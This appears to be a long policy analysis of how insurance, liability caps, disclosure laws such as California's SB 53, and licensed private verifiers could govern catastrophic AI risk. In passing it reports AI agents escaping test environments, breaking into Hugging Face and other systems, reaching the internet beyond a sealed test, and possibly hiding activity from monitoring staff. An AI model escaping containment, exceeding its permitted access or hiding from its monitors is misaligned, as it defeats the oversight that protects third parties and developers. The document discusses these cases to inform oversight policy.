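*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report by people from insurers, universities and AI companies, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning that it came from general policies that did not mention AI or include a charge for it. For example, if an agent gave a client disastrous advice, an insurer might have to pay under a professional liability policy because nobody had thought to exclude such claims.

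Insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, filed forms, effective January 2026, that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such forms. The filings show that insurers may exclude AI, but not how many customers have lost cover.

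A few insurers also sell insurance written for AI, either as separate policies or as additions to cyber insurance. These policies cover problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. The House bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, twenty times that amount. Existing business policies almost certainly exclude the worst cases, since according to Trout they don't cover war-like acts, radiological harm or the failure of critical infrastructure.

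Catastrophic AI risk is unattractive to insurers mainly because of features of the risk itself, rather than caution about new technology. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from criteria that Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982, which include whether losses occur at random, how large the largest loss could be, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does. Car accidents do well on all of these criteria, but an AI catastrophe could be deliberate, its losses have no obvious upper limit, and the developer knows far more about the risk than any insurer.

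One faulty model could also produce thousands of claims at once, because three companies supply more than 80 per cent of the models that businesses use. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model for now. They want dedicated arrangements to cover these losses later, but until those exist, a business would have no insurance against the failures it has least control over.

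### The case against relying on insurers

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz set out the sceptics' case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarises it, insurers often fail to control moral hazard, and some underprice their policies to attract customers. They may also help customers look careful to a court without making them safer, for instance by having them tick boxes or hide damaging information.

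Competition weakens an insurer's reasons to prevent losses. If one insurer spends $10 million learning how to stop AI agents from escaping their restrictions, and its customers become safer as a result, a rival that spent nothing can offer those customers a lower premium. AI developers face a similar problem when they publish safety research that their competitors can use.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff raised similar doubts about AI in 2025, drawing on the history of cyber insurance. They expect insurers to find it very hard to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, and to add exclusions until a policy covers little that matters. The 2026 market fits this prediction quite well, at least for catastrophes.

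Trout replies that an insurer doesn't need an exact price to be useful. It can refuse cover to companies without basic protections and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. A premium based only on scale wouldn't reward careful companies, but it might discourage all companies from expanding so fast. He also points out that a government agency would struggle to measure the same risks.

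Trout's evidence on pricing is mixed. In 2017 two large cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims that year. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced major attacks fairly well. The low payout shows that insurers could survive the attacks, but not that they had made their customers safer. An insurer that excludes the worst losses will also have low claims.

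Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't imagined than with those they have. Before September 2001 they commonly covered terrorism without charging for it. After the attacks they withdrew that coverage so fast that airlines and builders couldn't get the insurance their lenders required, and the federal government had to step in. A similar withdrawal after an AI disaster would hurt companies that had nothing to do with the disaster, and would come too late to prevent it.

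### Trout's two-step test

Trout accepts that insurance often fails to reduce harm, and proposes a test for predicting when it will succeed. The first step is to ask what makes uninsured companies careless, and whether an insurer could correct it. The second is to ask whether an insurer in that market would make the effort.

For frontier AI, he finds little to correct in ordinary accidents that hurt a developer's own customers. A business whose AI agent keeps deleting its files can switch to another developer, so the developer already has a reason to improve. He finds more to correct in catastrophes that hurt strangers, because developers are racing for customers, their founders tend to be optimists, and each company gets only part of the benefit of its safety research. Being judgment-proof matters less in his account, because the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion, which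 he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

On the second step, specialised insurers have the best records, especially mutuals, which their customers own. A mutual's members lose money when one of them has an accident, so they have a reason to share what they know and pressure careless members. An insurer with no competitors also keeps the benefit of its own safety research. But Trout sees a danger in combining a monopoly with negligence law. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the industry normally does, so a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low. He therefore prefers strict liability.

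He would require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each for named catastrophic risks, including biological attacks and infrastructure failure. The insurer would have to be financially strong, and could not be a single-company captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Governments would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool, at higher prices, if the developers didn't. He thinks a badly designed law would require many AI businesses to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents. Insurers would then compete on price and exclude catastrophes, while the richest developers would insure themselves through captives.

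This is a much better design, but $2 billion is small compared with the harms at issue. The $20 million precaution still wouldn't be worth buying for the $5 billion firm, because it would save only about $1 million in premiums on such a policy and $2.5 million in the firm's own expected liability. The insurer would have little reason to insist on the precaution either, because it pays nothing above the policy limit and so would also save only $1 million.

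Trout's argument therefore works only if precautions against a $2 billion accident also prevent larger ones. He thinks they would, to the extent that the two kinds of accident are related. Better monitoring of agents probably would prevent both, but an insurer might not pay attention to a precaution that matters only when an attacker is releasing a pandemic virus. Insurers also have little control over criminals, as Trout and colleagues concede.

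In Case A, the intrusion into Hugging Face, a catastrophe insurer might have been more useful. It could have required the developer to disclose earlier escapes before renewing its policy, and the developer would have risked losing its cover by hiding them. Insurers can make cover conditional on companies investigating themselves, which lawsuits tend to discourage.

### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

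*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a "coverage tower" for AI catastrophes, in which different sources pay for successive layers of a loss. Ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by a mutual of frontier developers and by investors in catastrophe bonds. A government would cover losses too large for the rest. The paper estimates that a catastrophe at the low end, costing tens of billions of dollars, would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay.

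A catastrophe bond lets an insurer pass part of a risk to investors, who might put $1 billion into a fund in return for a high rate of interest. If no catastrophe happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back. If one does, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Because the money is set aside before any disaster, these bonds are safer for victims than payments collected afterward from developers that may be close to bankruptcy.

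This safety is expensive because the $1 billion has to sit in the fund whether or not anything goes wrong. An ordinary insurer can use the same capital to back many policies, since it doesn't expect to pay on all of them at once. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. Investors also know much less about a frontier model than its developer does, so somebody would still have to assess the model before the bonds' prices could provide the useful estimate of risk that some people hope for.

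The report also suggests that coverage limits for businesses that use AI agents could reach the billions by 2030, at least 20 times those of the largest AI policies of 2026, if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Several contributors would profit from such a market, and the report notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim.

### The state as insurer of last resort

No private arrangement could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that governments insure the risks that nobody else can and charge developers for it in advance. Governments tend to rescue people and important companies after a disaster anyway, so developers already benefit from this protection without paying for it.

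A developer with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster in a given year would pay a $1 billion premium that year. If it halved the chance, it would pay $500 million. The premium works like a tax on danger, so it could influence developers even when no payout would be possible. Trout acknowledges that even a government is judgment-proof against human extinction, since it couldn't compensate anyone.

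He offers this as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages, partly because those damages depend on near misses, which may be hard to find. A premium requires no accident, plaintiff or jury, and developers pay it while they still have money. But the government would have to make the same guess about probability that is a problem for Weil's plan. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the right premium would be $10 million instead of $1 billion. Trout suggested in 2025 that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help set premiums, though he thought they needed considerable work first.

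The fees would return to the industry as money for safety research, through quadratic financing. Developers would contribute to research projects, and the fund would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four companies each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the fund. If one company alone gives $4 million, the fund adds nothing. This favours research that several companies find useful, but a few developers could agree to support each other's favourite projects and collect the subsidy.

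Public insurance does less to prevent harm when it isn't priced by risk. Trout's example is the American oil spill fund, which is financed mainly by a fixed tax on each barrel. A careful company pays the same rate as a careless one, so the fund helps victims but gives companies no reason to prevent spills. The federal terrorism insurance programme brought insurers back into the market after 2001, but Trout and colleagues describe it as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

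### Whether a cap on liability subsidises risk

A liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act makes insurance easier to sell because insurers know the most they could lose. It also leaves others to bear any harm above the cap, which weakens the developer's incentive to take precautions. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that risk. Without a cap, the precaution reduces the developer's expected liability by $50 million. With a cap of $16.3 billion, it reduces it by only about $8 million, so the developer would refuse the precaution.

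The same cap would not affect a developer worth $5 billion, because a court couldn't collect more than that anyway. Compulsory insurance would increase the amount available to the developer's victims. Combining insurance with a cap can therefore make small developers pay more for their risks and large ones pay less.

Price-Anderson goes further, because the reactor owners share the second layer equally. An owner that causes a $10 billion accident pays the same retrospective premium per reactor as every other owner. Presumably, owners are careful mostly because they could lose an expensive reactor or its licence, and because they face inspections that affect their premiums. An AI developer could lose much less physical property in an accident, since it could withdraw a faulty model and keep using the data centre.

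Critics of the Act call the cap an unjustified subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or not as quickly. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has produced modest net revenue for the American government. That is weak evidence against a subsidy, because no accident has yet come near the cap, and insurance against rare, large losses usually makes money until one occurs.

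The subsidy had a purpose in the 1950s, when Congress wanted a nuclear industry and electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without protection. AI companies, by contrast, are already investing enormous sums without a cap on their liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation may make the public pay for losses while companies keep the profits, and that countries could compete by offering developers easier terms.

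Trout thinks a high cap would do limited harm, because beyond some level of damages a developer has already taken most of the precautions it will take. This may be true of routine security, but delaying a profitable model for a year is also a precaution, and a company might do that only if it faced an even larger loss. The cap would be easier to defend if developers gave up legal defences or accepted security requirements in return. Reactor owners do both, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can check that they comply.

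## Disclosure and incident-reporting laws

A jury, an insurer or a regulator can't judge a frontier developer's precautions without knowing what they are. The first laws on frontier AI therefore concentrate on information. They require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow the practices they publish, report serious incidents to the government, and not punish employees who raise concerns. They don't require government approval before a model is released.

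California passed the first such law after a stricter attempt failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to hire outside auditors. Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

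### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under California's SB-53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how the whole company manages catastrophic risk. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds for deciding that a model could be dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models used only internally. The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

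Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and large developers must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

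National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

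Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for whistleblowing.

### The case for disclosure, and its weak points

Legislators know much less about frontier models than developers do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Requiring disclosure lets a legislature act early without deciding which safety practices are best, and gives it evidence for later laws.

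The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53, arguing that developers would spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". This objection is weaker after the intrusion into Hugging Face. A more lasting problem is that the public sees little of the evidence. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the public records law. Legislators and the governor can receive incident reports, but LAist notes that their copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker, but it leaves outsiders relying mostly on what developers publish about themselves.

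Publishing a safety framework also creates a standard to which the developer can be held. SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the attorney general can enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. A plaintiff in a negligence case might use the framework to show what the company considered careful. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

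Developers write their own standards, which gives them a reason to keep those standards vague. If one company promises four weeks of outside testing before each release, another promises "appropriate testing", and both test for one week, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that it is legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework. A developer can also replace a demanding promise with a weaker one, although it has to do so in public.

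Even a precise promise is hard to enforce if nobody checks whether it is kept. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Incident reports serve a different purpose, which is to let other companies learn. If one developer's agents find a way out of a test environment and the developer reports how, its competitors can close the same gap before their own agents find it. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. Every other company running agents in supposedly isolated systems had reason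 to want the details.

SB 53 is unlikely to supply such details, because the state will publish only anonymized, aggregated reports once a year, starting in 2027. A count of incidents could help legislators decide whether the problem is growing, but engineers couldn't use it to fix anything. Requiring companies to report the problems they discover may also discourage them from looking, as liability can.

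Whistleblowers can partly make up for this, since employees may know what a published report leaves out. But SB 53's main protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this excludes contractors, outside auditors and most other staff. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work would have to rely on other laws for protection.

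### California, New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. A voluntary Code of Practice details these duties, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares these laws, as does the Future of Privacy Forum.

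| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the EU AI Office designates |
| **What they disclose** | Public framework and transparency reports; internal-use risk summaries to the state | Public framework and transparency reports; ownership details to the state | As in New York | Framework to the EU AI Office |
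| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS); 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
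| **Outside audits** | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use them | As in California | Compulsory every year | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| **Dates** | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Signed July 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The state laws differ mainly on deadlines, audits and penalties. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, in New York's case after fierce industry opposition. CSIS says New York also dropped its whistleblower protections. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* says all three states have such protections, but the Future of Privacy Forum mentions them only in California and Illinois, which fits CSIS's account.

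European law covers more models and more kinds of harm than American law. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the American threshold of 10^26 operations and about fifteen between that and the European threshold of 10^25. The gap may not last, since analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models above the American threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the European Code of Practice, a company must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and harm to someone's health, rights or property, or to the environment, within 15.

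The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in delayed sales. If a court treated the failure to report as one violation, a fine of $1 million or $3 million would give the developer no financial reason to report, even if it was certain to be caught. The federal draft that became the House bill counts each day as a separate violation, so failing to report for 60 days could cost $60 million. The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million. Bad publicity may deter American developers more than the fines do, but only if the public finds out.

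### The first year of SB 53

California's new AI safety law didn't apply to the intrusion into Hugging Face (Case A), even though the incident was an obvious test of it. The state said the incident, in which nobody died or was injured, fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

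Mission Local reports that SB 53 also failed to cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or an incident in May in which agents tied to OpenAI hijacked a German website. The public learned of these events from companies that chose to disclose them, from a victim, and from reporters. Nobody outside the industry knows how many similar events companies have not disclosed.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal is fairly narrow, since OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). That would include the Hugging Face intrusion, but not agents that take over the developer's own computers.

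If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, a subpoena revealed dozens of incidents that the state had not learned about from incident reports under SB 53. The state alleges more than 80 losses of control, based on what it says OpenAI told the attorney general's office. The resulting lawsuit relies on older, more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves.

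SB 53 has probably done more to make developers write down their policies. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet the requirements of all three states. Such documents existed before, but they varied widely. According to CSIS, a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A legal duty to publish the results should make such omissions easier to notice.

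How much detail a framework needs is among the decisions that Singer and colleagues think California still has to get right. The others include which companies to cover and how to sort reports of incidents by urgency. They also want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They describe SB 53 as a "critical first step", and its value as evidence for later laws will depend heavily on these choices. (One member of the writing group has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

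### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 covers companies based partly on their models, through the compute threshold, and partly on their revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argued for focusing on the company. Entity-based regulation would cover the few largest developers, identified, for example, by annual spending on AI research and development. Its duties would apply to a company's activities generally, whichever model they involved.

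This approach makes sense because training compute is an imperfect sign of danger. As training methods become more efficient, a model below the threshold may match the capabilities of today's frontier models. A company could also train a dozen models at 9 × 10^25 operations each, using more than ten times the threshold in total, and never become a frontier developer under the American laws. A test based on total spending would be much harder to avoid in this way.

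Many dangers also come from how a company works. In Case A, the people who rebuilt OpenAI's internal service didn't know what their colleagues had seen a month earlier. A duty to have competent security and incident response would address that problem, while a rule about testing each model before release would not. SB 53 already does this in part by requiring frameworks to cover internal governance and internal use.

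Revenue is a weaker test than spending for identifying major developers. Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model above the threshold but has nothing to sell. SB 53 would require it to report incidents but not to publish a framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. Under a spending test, it would count as a major developer.

The main objection to exempting smaller models and developers is that a small company might build something dangerous. In his veto of SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million to train, though the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more. To reach cheaper models, a Michigan bill would cover any model with more than $5 million in compute costs if its developer had also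 spent more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. The EU lets its AI Office add smaller models individually.

Neither the spending test nor the Michigan bill would cover the stranger in Case B, who alters an open-weight model on a private computer. Entity-based rules seem well suited to disclosure, because large companies can afford the paperwork and have much to disclose. They work less well when the danger comes from a model that anyone can copy.

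### State or federal rules

Since 2025 federal politicians have repeatedly tried to preempt (override) state AI laws. A budget bill that year included a provision to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

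In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower trade, in which states would lose the power to regulate the development of models for three years but could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers would have federal duties much like those in SB 53, with outside audits every six months. Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the package would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

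Supporters of preemption say companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, and that California and New York shouldn't dictate policy for everyone else. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state AI bills risk violating the Constitution, which courts read as preventing states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce even when Congress hasn't acted. They think the costs of these bills fall largely outside the state and far outweigh the local benefits. Their article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

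Most of the bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so their number is a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers. The three frontier laws are so similar that OpenAI could write one framework for all of them, and the company has said they are starting to form "a de facto national framework". Thierer's democratic objection is harder to answer. These laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, so a company that wants a single policy will tend to follow the strictest state's rules, which voters in other states had no say in.

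Wiener replied that it is "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing as well (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). CSIS argues more practically that states have tested several approaches Congress could copy. Illinois, for instance, will show whether annual audits work. But the federal government has advantages, including access to classified intelligence, and CAISI already has agreements to evaluate models from five major developers before release.

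The federal law's effect on state rules depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A federal ceiling would override New York's shorter deadline, while a floor would let New York keep it and let other states set stricter rules.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. By December, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a federal floor that would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have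 to be reintroduced.

A floor would keep some of the variety that companies complain about, and it could be hard to apply. The June draft required reports of some incidents that caused no harm, while New York requires faster reports on a narrower set of incidents. A court would have to decide which is "less stringent", or compare the laws one provision at a time.

### Applying disclosure to Case C

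In Case C, a company loses control of agents on its own computers while training a model that no customer has used. A useful disclosure law would ensure that someone outside the company finds out quickly.

SB 53 might not require the company to report the incident. Nobody has suffered harm, so the only category of incident that could apply is deception. The statute covers deception only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company would probably have to report if the agents had hidden their activity from the staff monitoring them, but it could argue that it had no duty to report if they had taken over the machines in plain view. The next summary of internal-use risks might be nearly three months away, and the company might leave the incident out on the grounds that training a model doesn't count as using it.

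An employee could warn the state sooner. SB 53 would protect a safety team member who did so, but perhaps not the technician who tried to shut the machines down. In Illinois, an auditor might find the incident in the company's records, but up to a year later. European duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so it is less clear how they would apply to a model that was never released.

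The House bill's July text handles this case better, because it makes loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. The June draft had a similar rule but allowed 15 days for a report unless there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Agents could keep spreading during that time. In Case A, ten days passed between the agents' entry into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's public admission. A prompt report would let officials warn the operators of other networks, but the reporting duty alone would not give anyone the power to stop the training run.

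## Licensed private verifiers

SB 53 requires developers to publish their precautions but doesn't assign anyone to check whether they are good enough. Government inspectors could do this if the government could hire enough people who understand frontier models. Some legislators would rather license private organisations to do it at the developers' expense.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023) develop this idea most fully in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was affiliated with OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark worked for Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that such a scheme would regulate.

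Hadfield and Clark argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it, and tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, which have the expertise but don't answer to voters. At the International Organization for Standardization, most of the experts on technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public has to buy the finished standards to read them. This hardly mattered for standards on things like screw threads, but Hadfield and Clark object to it when a committee decides how to measure bias in automated decisions, which is a question of law and values as well as statistics.

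In a regulatory market, the government would decide what result it wants and leave private regulators to work out how to get it. In one example, the government sets a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. Organisations that want to regulate car companies apply for a licence, and each has to show that its methods would keep accidents below that rate. Every car company must then hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator might write rules and inspect for compliance, or it might run software over the cars' data to find risky driving. The government can also authorise it to collect fines. The government keeps counting accidents, and if the cars under one regulator crash too often, that regulator can lose its licence.

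All the regulators must meet the same target, so in theory they compete on price and efficiency, not on leniency. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to prevent crashes will win customers, which gives investors a reason to fund better safety technology. The government's job also becomes more manageable. Hadfield and Clark imagine it overseeing 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and they expect the regulators to watch one another for cheating.

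A private regulator designs requirements and can enforce them, whereas an ordinary auditor only checks a company against an existing standard and reports the result. Private regulation also differs from self-regulation because the government chooses the goal and can put a failing regulator out of business.

### Judging verifiers without a catastrophe to count

A government can't judge verifiers by counting AI catastrophes the way it can count car crashes, because a good verifier and a terrible one will probably both have no catastrophes on record for years. Withdrawing a licence after the first catastrophe would be too late. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, but it would be using private verifiers because it lacks the technical knowledge this requires.

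A regulator could judge verifiers by the number of near misses, such as how often a developer's agents escape from tests. But a verifier that could lose its licence over a high count would have a reason not to look hard for near misses.

The market would also be tiny. Hadfield and Clark say competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate, and frontier AI has only a few more than that. If five developers shared three verifiers, a verifier with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark don't claim regulatory markets suit every kind of AI, and the frontier may be one of the harder cases.

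### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It borrows the licensed verifier from regulatory markets and combines it with disclosure rules like California's. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computation threshold | Transparency reports and incident reports |
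| Large frontier | Over the previous 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

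A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion but earned only $1 billion would not need a verifier, even if it had the most capable model.

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. According to Trahan's office (2026), this official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. The text gives no power to lower them. If better training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

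In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while the verifier assesses whether that framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate. If a developer promises one week of safety testing and does it, it passes the audit, but the verifier could still tell it that one week is too short.

### The standard a verifier applies

Hadfield and Clark want the government to set the required outcome. The bill sets one only loosely, through its test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

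Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer refused to spend $20 million to halve the risk, because the bill compares the model's total benefit with its total risk, not the cost of another precaution with the harm it would prevent. Negligence law makes roughly that second comparison. The Under Secretary, who also sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, could partly fix this by regulation.

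Honest verifiers could also reach opposite conclusions. If a second verifier put the chance of the same disaster at 1 in 100, it would estimate the expected harm at $100 billion and the model would fail. The developer would prefer to hire the first verifier.

### How verification would work

To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with the technology. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan turns out to be misleading, if the organisation loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

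A verifier also loses its licence if the models it has approved don't meet the standard. It can defend itself by showing that it found the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer ignored. This rule is sensible because it gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. It may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to spot.

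The verifier reports at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier decides between reports that new information overturns an earlier conclusion, it must report again within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to stop. The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the regular reports.

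Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives, a very large developer must give its verifier timely access to whatever staff, systems and unredacted records the verifier reasonably needs. The verifier's report must describe any important limits on its access. The assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally. These powers would have helped in Case A, the intrusion into Hugging Face, where OpenAI decided which week of the incident METR and Redwood Research would analyse.

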